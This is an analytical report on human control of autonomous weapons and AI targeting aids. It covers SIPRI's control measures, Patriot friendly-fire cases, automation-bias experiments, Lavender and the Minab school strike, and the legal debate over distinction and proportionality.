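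The legal reason is that a commander has to judge an attack using assumptions made before launch. These may be wrong within minutes in a busy town but are likely to hold for longer in an empty desert. The ethical reason is that fewer bystanders are at risk. Armed forces can use the same measures to keep their own troops away from the weapon. But a warning does not transfer the legal duty to the people who hear it, and users must still judge whether each attack is lawful.

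Mines show that such controls can fail. Nobody can supervise a buried mine, so armies relied on fences and signs to keep people away. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that these measures did not protect civilians well enough. The comparison is inexact because a minefield stays dangerous for years after the soldiers leave, while a navy may have to enforce an exclusion zone for only an hour.

More generally, a force can usually control a place only if it already has some power over it. A force defending its own base can fence off the surrounding land, but a force hunting for radars behind enemy lines cannot fence off a town and can only choose to attack somewhere else. The law also protects enemy soldiers who surrender or are wounded after the weapon is activated, and a barrier cannot keep them out.

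### Supervision by the user

The remaining measures concern how the user interacts with the weapon. A supervisor watches the weapon work and can veto a strike, abort the mission or switch the weapon off. If a person actively controls the choice of every target, the weapon is remotely controlled and not an AWS. But Boulanin and colleagues warn that if this person only rubber-stamps the machine's calculations, the weapon may be an AWS "masquerading" as a remotely controlled system.

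The law requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, so they need up-to-date information and a way to intervene. Supervision also matters ethically, because a supervisor can show mercy even where the law would allow the attack, whereas a weapon strikes whenever sensor readings match its target profile. Armed forces also want supervisors to handle situations that programmers did not anticipate.

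Boulanin and colleagues think the law requires supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. They expect weapons that attack people to need it in every case, because a fighter can surrender at any moment. The supervisor needs a communication link, a clear view of the target and its surroundings, and enough time. The delay between a command and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and a veto that takes a minute to arrive cannot stop a weapon that strikes within seconds. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, suggests in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that designers may have to slow autonomous systems down to human speed.

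Supervision may also take more people than one would expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the safe ratio of people to machines:

*N*<sub>h</sub> = *N*<sub>v</sub> + *N*<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here *N*<sub>h</sub> is the number of people needed, *N*<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and *N*<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry, with one more person as a safety officer. A single drone with one payload would need three people. Twenty such drones would need 41 people if one team supervised them as a group, or 60 if each had its own team. Even the single team would have about two people per drone. Having more supervisors does not guarantee good supervision, because people's attention drifts when a machine does most of the work.

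### Why the measures have to be combined

If one kind of measure is weak, a user can partly make up for it by strengthening the others. Where an enemy may jam the communication link, the user can restrict the weapon to fewer types of target and add a fail-safe. The crew of a ship under attack from many missiles has no time to consider each shot, so it has to rely on a narrow target profile and on keeping civilian aircraft away. Supervision and tight limits on the weapon become more important in a place that the user can neither clear nor predict.

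Boulanin and colleagues expect users to need all three kinds of measure in most foreseeable circumstances, because each addresses risks that the others do not. A narrow target profile does not protect a family camped beside a radar. An exclusion zone keeps the family away, but does not stop faulty software from attacking a friendly vehicle. A supervisor might notice either problem, unless the communications link fails or the supervisor is watching something else.

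They allow that supervision might not be needed in some narrow cases, if the weapon attacks only objects and the other controls reliably protect civilians. The strike on radars in an empty desert, discussed above, could be such a case. In a populated town where communications are jammed, the user can neither supervise the weapon nor clear the area, and no target profile can fully compensate for that. If the remaining measures cannot provide reasonable certainty, it follows that the user should not launch the weapon.

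### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the measures work together. A munition searches 50 square kilometres for enemy radars and mistakes 5% of similar-looking civilian objects for targets. The expected number of mistaken identifications is the area multiplied by the number of such objects per square kilometre and by the error rate. In open country with 0.02 objects per square kilometre, this is 50 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.05. Near a town with 2 objects per square kilometre, it is 5.

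| Area searched (km²) | Similar civilian objects per km² | Objects in the area | Expected mistakes | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 5 | 99% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 40% |

The last column assumes that the munition examines each object once and that its errors are independent. The weapon and its software are identical in the first two rows, but the expected number of mistakes is a hundred times higher near the town. Cutting the area to 5 square kilometres reduces the expected number from 5 to 0.5, which still leaves a 40% chance of at least one mistake.

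Supervision also reduces the expected number of mistaken strikes. If an operator catches 80% of the mistakes before the munition strikes, the expected number in the smaller area falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If jamming cuts the link, it rises back to 0.5. To return to 0.1 without an operator, the commander would have to replace supervision with a stricter limit on the setting, either by shrinking the area to 1 square kilometre or by finding a place with only 0.4 similar objects per square kilometre.

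A weapon that can strike repeatedly may attack every object it misidentifies. A cap of one engagement limits the damage to one object, but that object may well be the wrong one. Suppose the area contains two real radars, and the munition recognises both, searches in random order and attacks the first match it finds, without an operator. In the 50 square kilometres near the town, it would hit a civilian object about 68% of the time. In the smaller area, it would do so about 15% of the time, provided that the commander knew enough to draw the boundary around both radars. The cap also makes the weapon less effective militarily, because at least one radar always survives.

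Errors are seldom independent, and the sum does not account for this. If the software always mistakes one model of satellite dish for a radar, it may attack every dish of that model in the town. An error rate measured in tests may not hold in smoke, or against an enemy who sets out decoys. The sum also counts objects rather than people, so a dish on an empty roof counts as much as one on a hospital. A real radar beside a crowded school adds nothing to the total, because the munition identifies it correctly, yet attacking it might be unlawful. The table also does not show how many expected mistakes would be acceptable.

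### The five recommendations

Boulanin and colleagues address five recommendations to states:

1. Concentrate on working out, and agreeing, how measures for human control apply in practice.
2. Use the three kinds of measure as a basis for any international limits, whether these are new rules, standards or best practices.
3. Clarify where IHL already limits AWS and where new rules or guidance may be needed.
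4. Build any new rules on the existing law and on how armed forces already use these weapons, and frame them as duties for people instead of technological fixes.
5. Consider human control from the start, when studying, developing and buying weapons.

The recommendations do not include a ban or a call for a treaty, and the report states that its findings do not prejudge how states should regulate AWS. It also advises against writing detailed technical criteria into rules, partly so that the rules stay relevant as technology changes. Under this approach, a rule would limit how long a weapon may search, for example, but would not specify an error rate for its software. SIPRI itself took up the third recommendation in later legal studies.

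### Influence at the United Nations

The scheme soon became a common way to describe human control. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) describes the three kinds of control as now "widely considered" to impose practical limits on AWS, and credits SIPRI and the ICRC with proposing them. Puscas also found a similar classification in the GGE chair's summary of the 2020 discussions, which mentions constraints on the weapon's tasks, target profiles, time-frame and movement, on its operating environment, and on the interaction between people and the weapon. The chair may not have taken this classification from SIPRI, since Boulanin and colleagues had themselves drawn on existing military practice and earlier proposals.

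UNIDIR also ran exercises that support the view that control has to vary with the situation. Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021), in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe six of them, held between September 2020 and June 2021 with 198 experts from 75 countries. The experts considered four scenarios in a land war between two states, which varied in the type of target and the risk to civilians. For each step of an attack, from finding the target to assessing the damage, they chose between direct control, human approval, supervision and full autonomy. Persi Paoli and colleagues concluded that the right level of control depends on factors including the weapon, operation, environment, target and adversary. The exercises recorded what the experts believed but did not test whether their choices would have prevented mistakes.

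Of the three kinds of limit, the GGE's own texts have adopted those on the weapon most fully. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group said in its 2023 report that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The group's December 2025 draft lists the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, which are most of the quantities that a commander could limit in the radar example. It would also confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

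That draft's requirements for supervision are much weaker. States should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a munition with a timer and no communication link could comply. The draft calls for understandable interfaces and training, but does not expressly require anyone to watch the weapon during an attack. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) also objected that the group had deleted an earlier demand for effects to be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The draft still requires that users can adequately anticipate and control the effects, which is the main point of SIPRI's diagnosis, but no longer requires that users can explain them.

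### How much control is enough

Critics can fairly object that the scheme never specifies how much control is enough. Two officers could both accept it and still disagree about whether to launch given the 40% chance of a mistake in the radar example. Neither the phrase "reasonable certainty" nor the list of measures includes a scale that would settle the disagreement. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the GGE was still asking delegations in 2025 which factors should determine the necessary amount and timing of control.

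Boulanin and colleagues would answer that no single combination suits every situation, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) warn that a uniform rule for all weapons may be inadequate. The scheme also has more content than the objection suggests, since it would, for instance, require supervision of any weapon that attacks people. It would also bar users from relying on assumptions made before launch when targets are among civilians and conditions change quickly.

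States could turn some of these judgements into fixed rules. The ICRC (2026) has since proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. Both rules would be easier to apply than "reasonable certainty", because an officer would not have to estimate probabilities. But they would not determine how large an area a munition may search for a lawful type of target, so some uncertainty would remain.

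### Whether limits survive in war

Users may also loosen the limits once a war is going badly. The area and duration of a search are often settings that users can change, and a commander who has failed to find a radar in 5 square kilometres will be tempted to search 50. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that many experts expected armed forces to introduce autonomy gradually, and only where it met their standards of reliability. But they add that reckless actors might put fragile AI into critical roles as soon as they could, to gain a military advantage.

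Armed forces have their own reasons to keep control. Boulanin and colleagues point out that commanders have historically used technology to gain more control over force, and that they want weapons to be safe for their own side. This argument is persuasive about friendly fire but less so about civilians in enemy territory, since widening a weapon's search area there puts most of the extra risk on them rather than on the commander's own troops.

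Boulanin and colleagues want legal reviewers to help engineers turn the requirements for control into design decisions before a weapon enters service. Designers can make limits harder to change by building them into the hardware. A gun bolted to a ship cannot move into a town, and a munition with fuel for fifteen minutes cannot search for hours. Limits that exist only in software are weaker, because an army can rewrite them during a war and outsiders would have difficulty finding out. But physical limits also restrict a weapon where it would be safe to use. A munition that can fly for only fifteen minutes is of little use against a distant radar, even in an empty desert where a longer search would endanger nobody.

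## Whether people really control the weapons they supervise

If the limits set before launch are too loose, the remaining safeguard is a person who watches the weapon and can stop it. Armed forces also defend software that recommends targets by saying that a person must still approve each strike. But the people at the controls can have little real control. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, began working on the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that officials often claim to meet the requirement for human control with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

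### How supervision fails

Supervision can fail because the supervisor trusts the machine too much, does not know what is happening, or has too little time.

Automation bias is excessive trust in automated systems. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish two forms. Operators make an error of commission when they follow a machine's bad advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

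Operators can also lose situational awareness, an up-to-date understanding of their surroundings and what is likely to happen next. Hawley reports that people who only monitor a system notice problems later, take longer to step in, and lose skills through lack of practice. An American general described the work of a Patriot crew as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

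Even an alert and sceptical operator may not have time to check a target, because checking means consulting other sources. Lack of time, too much trust in the machine and losing track of the battle need different remedies. Operators who see no reason to check a target will not do so just because they have more time, and a warning against trusting the machine does not help those who have lost track of the battle.

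Rejecting sound machine advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, whose three crew members died (Hawley 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*).

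The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the loss of a Tornado jet on 22 March. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was faulty, and Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed the missile was coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They fired, but if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

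Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before the system fired. Then radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, an officer ordered units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the units were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. The officer either did not know the units were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment, and so took the step that commanders had added to increase human control without realising that it would launch a missile.

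Trusting the system was especially risky because real missiles were so rare. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during a month in which Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles, according to a study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, reported by SpaceNews. If Patriot had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have raised about four false alarms, nearly a third of the total. The error rate is invented, and many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, but the example shows why a very accurate system can still be wrong in a large share of the cases that reach an operator.

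The crews do not deserve all the blame. Hawley traces their overtrust to designers who left people whatever tasks the machine could not do, without checking whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to argue that flaws in software development and procurement contribute to military accidents. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that more attentive operators would have been only part of the remedy. Two incidents also cannot show how often supervision fails, since nobody has published a count of the mistaken launches that operators prevented.

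### Experiments on advice from machines

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished testing and training, and whether its advice was correct.

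People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, their main measure is how often people changed their answers, which is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants also got just 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

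In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) briefly showed participants eight images, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. Participants then had to recall which symbol had appeared on one of the images. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, so its advice was worthless. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

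In a laboratory experiment, 135 participants reversed their answers in 58% of the cases in which a robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. In an online version, 423 participants reversed their answers in 67% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robots had told participants that their advice could be wrong. But the participants were unsure of their own answers, and they never learned whether the advice was accurate. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets.

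The closest evidence on military users comes from Kahn and colleagues, who gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the nine-country survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the AI had been thoroughly tested as when it was still in testing, a difference that hardly affected the civilians.

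Both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials by Kahn and colleagues' count. That figure may be too high, because the number of trials they counted roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. They may therefore have included people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

Civilians therefore seem to be a poor guide to how much trained people overtrust a machine, although the cadets overtrusted it too. Training may not explain the difference. The civilians took part in 2022, before chatbots were common, and the cadets did much better during practice, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The cadets were also not experienced operators and faced no real threat. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training, which encouraged trust in the system.

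In all these experiments, people formed their own view before they received advice. An officer who reviews a list of targets sees the software's answer first, so the experiments may underestimate the problem. People may also be more sceptical of some kinds of advice than others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a machine understood right and wrong. An officer might refuse to let software decide whether an attack is justified but still accept its claim that a building is a barracks.

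### Software that recommends targets

Advisory software that identifies aircraft is a simple decision-support system. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (June 2025) compares such systems with autonomous weapons. It divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and choosing how to attack them, carrying out the attack, and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons operate only during the attack itself. Decision-support systems can contribute in every phase, although their use in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration.

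| | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Carry out a decision that people made in general terms | Inform a person's decision about a particular target |
| How a false identification causes harm | The weapon attacks unless something stops it | A person believes it and acts on it |
| Main legal concern | Whether judgements made before activation still hold | How far people may rely on the software |

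Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems share many risks. The software in either may be opaque, depend on poor data, be vulnerable to enemy deception or fail in unfamiliar surroundings. Decision-support systems can also distort people's understanding of the battlefield, and they speed up decisions, which leaves less time to discover that civilians are present.

The two categories can overlap in practice. A Patriot battery, for example, changes category when its crew switches its mode. SIPRI warns that a decision-support system becomes a "de facto" autonomous weapon if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. This risk depends partly on whether the software connects directly to a weapon and on the rules about who may authorise a strike.

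SIPRI offers governments three options. They could add decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, which would draw on more than a decade of expertise. But those talks have mostly avoided questions specific to AI, and such a broad subject could overload them. Governments could instead start a separate process, which could cover more but would take time and money and might produce rules that conflict with those on autonomous weapons. Or they could rely only on general principles for military AI, which would be flexible but probably too vague to address particular risks. SIPRI considers all three defensible and recommends that states examine whether they need a separate process. The Dutch peace organisation PAX goes much further. Its *When algorithms go to war* calls for a moratorium on AI for the use of force, including in decision-support systems, until there are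 international rules and effective safeguards.

If governments regulate only autonomous weapons, an army could avoid the rules by adding a person who approves every strike without checking it.

### Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known test of whether human approval of strikes amounts to real control. The Israeli military acknowledges that its analysts use software to help find targets. SIPRI describes one such system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), which reportedly recommends targets based on combined intelligence. People formally authorise the strikes, but the process is reportedly designed to move quickly from recommendation to attack.

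The more serious allegations concern Lavender, a system that reportedly marked individual people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. If those figures are right, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The six also said that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

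The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also consider the claim about seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

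Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement without the army's records, but it affects what the case shows about supervision. If the officers' account is accurate, people approved strikes without exercising judgement. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the officers may have applied their orders faithfully, and the important decision was the commanders' choice of how much uncertainty to tolerate, which better-trained reviewers would do little to correct.

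### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), by 2016 a wall separated the school from the compound, and the school had its own website. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and uses Anthropic's Claude model to help rank targets. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

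Most public information about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from Bloomberg's report on an internal Pentagon investigation. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* summarises it, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that, according to officials, some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

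Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry when the retired US general David Petraeus said in late October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The available reporting does not establish that AI independently chose to attack the school. Former officials have blamed the people who left outdated information in the system.

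If staff did take the lack of a warning from Maven as reassurance, they made an error of omission, a kind of error that the experiments with cadets and civilians did not test. More time alone might not have saved the school, because an officer who spent an hour checking the target against the same database would have found the same wrong entry.

### Approval or limits

A rule that requires a person to approve every strike may therefore protect civilians much less than it appears to. Suppose staff review 100 proposed targets a day, five of them wrong, and catch four of the five, so that one mistaken strike goes ahead. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, 50 of them wrong, and the hurried staff catch only half of the mistakes, 25 mistaken strikes go ahead. A person has approved every strike in both cases. Such an increase in speed is plausible, since Kahn and colleagues report that an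 American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

The same rule would forbid the munition that hunts for radars in an empty desert, although its limits may give people better control. But limits set in advance also depend on what people know. A commander whose map is as outdated as the Minab database might send the munition to a desert that now contains a school. Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles were also limits set in advance, and they were broad enough to include a Tornado. Approval has some value even when it works badly, since a reviewer who catches one mistake in five still saves lives. The dilemma is therefore a good argument for rules that require more than an approver.

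### Ways to make supervision work

Hawley wants crews to work through difficult cases so that they learn when to trust a system and when to question it. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot operators to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests, crews again made similar mistakes when they faced situations they had not rehearsed. Training probably helps, but armies tend not to give crews enough of it or keep them in the same job long enough.

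Better interfaces could also help. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or showing it only on request. Their participants had already committed to an answer and still usually deferred to the advice, so changing the order may not be enough. An interface could instead show what a recommendation is based on, including how old the intelligence is. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir built tools after the Minab strike to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies. Such tools may catch errors that people miss, but staff could come to rely on them just as uncritically.

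The case for more time is strongest for planned attacks. The Tornado would probably have survived a delay, but if it had been a missile, as the Patriot crew believed, waiting could have killed them. Hawley accepts that people cannot approve each shot when many missiles arrive at once. A building, however, will usually still be there the next day. Officials told Bloomberg that in the Minab case, the order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Commanders can ease this kind of time pressure by changing the order, but they have little control over how fast a missile arrives.

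Tighter limits can compensate when operators have little time to decide. The British inquiry concluded that Patriot's criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have, instead of types from around the world. After the loss of the F/A-18, the US Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft, but the approval process was often too slow for defence against ballistic missiles. The delays did not harm the troops the units protected, because there were no more missiles to intercept.

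## Can autonomous weapons obey the law of armed conflict?

An attack is not lawful merely because a person approved it or because the weapon stayed within its limits. The attacker must also aim at a lawful target and must not expect excessive harm to civilians. Many people who want to restrict autonomous weapons doubt that users can meet these requirements. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A lawful attack requires judgements about people's status, their conduct and the circumstances.
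2. Machines cannot make these judgements reliably, or the law reserves them for people.
3. States should therefore restrict weapons that attack without such judgements.

The second premise contains two claims. The claim that machines are unreliable may become false as software improves. The claim that the law reserves these judgements for people would still hold if the software were perfect. The argument also assumes that a commander cannot make the judgements before launching the weapon.

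### A soldier, a rifle and a bus

Suppose a commander launches a munition that attacks enemy soldiers, and ten minutes later one of them surrenders. Attacking that soldier is now unlawful. The commander could not have known about the surrender at launch, so either the munition must recognise it or a supervisor must notice it and intervene. The ICRC points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium, for example, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it only as a request to talk. Sensors may also have difficulty distinguishing a soldier laying down a rifle from one preparing to raise it.

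Armies lawfully use artillery shells, which cannot recognise a surrender either. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two of the decision to fire, while a loitering munition may strike hours later, leaving far more time for a soldier's status to change. The ICRC adds that using such weapons in large numbers could violate the ban on denying quarter, that is, on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

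A camera may recognise a civilian's rifle very reliably, but whether the civilian may lawfully be attacked depends on what they are doing with it. Soldiers may attack a farmer who is shooting at them, but not one who is guarding sheep. Two thefts of weapons from a military base could also look identical on video, but in the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals them for personal gain keeps legal protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as they take part in the hostilities.

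People also find such cases hard, so the law requires them to presume that someone is a civilian if they are in doubt. Programmers could imitate this rule by making a weapon hold fire unless its confidence is high. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a SIPRI report (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), describes a workshop at which most or all of the legal experts accepted this as an extra safeguard but not as a substitute for human judgement. The safeguard would work only if the software's confidence level reflected its uncertainty about whether the person is a civilian. A program may be 99% confident that it has detected a rifle but have no information about why the farmer is carrying it.

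The third case is a bus that carried troops to the front an hour ago. Its use made it a military objective while the troops were on board, but now that they have left, it is normally a civilian object again, unless the enemy intends to use it for more troops. The bus looks the same in both cases, so an officer who saw only the current image would do no better than a machine. Software connected to continuous surveillance might even have a fuller record than the officer of where the bus had been. But a commander who launches a munition with "bus" in its target profile cannot know in advance what each bus will be doing when the munition detects it.

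All three cases support the premise that attackers must judge status, conduct and context. They are weaker evidence that machines could never do so, because part of the difficulty is missing information, which would also prevent a person from judging correctly.

### Why proportionality is harder to automate than distinction

The principle of distinction depends largely on facts. A farmer, for example, either is or is not taking part in the fighting, even if nobody watching can tell. Proportionality requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit of measurement.

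Software can help with parts of the comparison, such as estimating the blast radius and counting the people inside it. But to automate the whole comparison, a programmer would need a rule such as "hold fire if *h* > *k* × *a*", where *h* is the expected civilian harm, *a* is the military advantage and *k* is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. The law provides no scale for *a* and no value for *k*. According to Bruun and colleagues, participants in the SIPRI workshop noted that someone would have to be willing to put numbers on these values.

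The military advantage of a strike also depends on events the weapon may not be able to detect. Destroying a radar may be very valuable an hour before an air raid and almost worthless once commanders have cancelled the raid, although the radar looks the same. The ICRC accepts that a force attacking several radars to break an air-defence system may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. A munition that made this assessment by itself would need up-to-date information about the plan.

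An attack can harm civilians far beyond the blast. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, a UNIDIR study (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), describes a hypothetical enemy command post inside a hydroelectric dam. An attacker would have to consider the workers at the dam, the loss of power and water for civilians, and the danger of a flood. Even if a program correctly identified every soldier at the dam, that would not settle whether to attack.

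Commanders can avoid some of the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage by making a weapon hold fire whenever it detects anyone near the target, or by using it only where there are no civilians. Such rules are easier to program because they do not require assigning a value to civilian lives. They would sometimes stop attacks that the law allows, which is a military disadvantage but does not make the weapon unlawful. But a sensor may miss people inside a building, and a rule about who is near the target does not cover harm elsewhere, such as a hospital losing its electricity.

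### A classifier that is right 99% of the time

Even distinction requires very high accuracy when civilians greatly outnumber combatants. Suppose a weapon monitors a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are combatants, and its classifier correctly identifies 99% of combatants and 99% of civilians. It marks 99 combatants as targets, but it also marks 1% of the 9,900 civilians, which is another 99 people, so half of the people it marks are civilians.

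In general, if *p* is the proportion of combatants and *e* is the error rate for both groups, the proportion of civilians among those marked is:

(1 − *p*)*e* / [(1 − *p*)*e* + *p*(1 − *e*)]

The result depends heavily on where the commander uses the weapon:

| Combatants among 10,000 people | Combatants marked | Civilians marked | Civilians as a share of those marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
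| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

To reduce the share to 1% in the town with 100 combatants, the classifier would have to be wrong about only one civilian in 9,900 while still recognising 99% of the combatants.

The same arithmetic applies to people. A sentry who was right 99% of the time would also suspect as many civilians as combatants, and would need to check further before shooting. A machine could also check further, using a second classifier. If that classifier were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, it would clear 98 of the 99 civilians and confirm 98 of the 99 combatants. In practice, the same things, such as a shovel that looks like a rifle, would probably fool both classifiers.

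It is also unclear what error rate would be lawful. Bruun and colleagues point out that IHL sets no numerical standard for accuracy. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify each target, so they could not excuse a careless strike by citing the weapon's low average error rate.

### Arkin's reply and Sharkey's answer

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots need only obey the law better than soldiers do, not perfectly. He cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

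Arkin gave several reasons to expect machines to do better. They feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge, so they would not massacre villagers after losing a comrade. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has reliably identified a target, even at the risk of being destroyed. Its sensors may see more than a soldier can, and it can combine information from many sources faster. It would also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect, which Arkin thought contributed to the Vincennes disaster. Robots working beside soldiers could also report the crimes they observed.

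Arkin proposed a program called an "ethical governor" that would compare each proposed attack with constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and block any attack that violated one. He did not claim that existing robots met this standard, and he supported a moratorium until they could. He expected robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow tasks such as clearing buildings.

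Some governments make similar arguments. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, quote Russia's view that autonomous weapons reduce the risk of mistakes caused by an operator's mental state or "ethical, religious or moral attitudes". But those attitudes can also lead an operator to refuse an unlawful order, so removing them has a disadvantage too.

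The British roboticist Noel Sharkey replied in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that robots could not apply the principle of distinction. Their sensors and vision software could not reliably separate civilians from combatants or recognise surrender. Programmers also had no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, because the law defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. And robots lacked the common sense to understand unusual situations, such as children whom fighters have forced to carry empty rifles, or insurgents burying their dead. If Sharkey is right, the ethical governor could misapply even correct rules because the robot would misjudge who is a lawful target.

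Sharkey also divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing a weapon and an aiming point that limit the harm from an attack, which software already helps with. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Sharkey thought this required a human judgement for which there was no measure.

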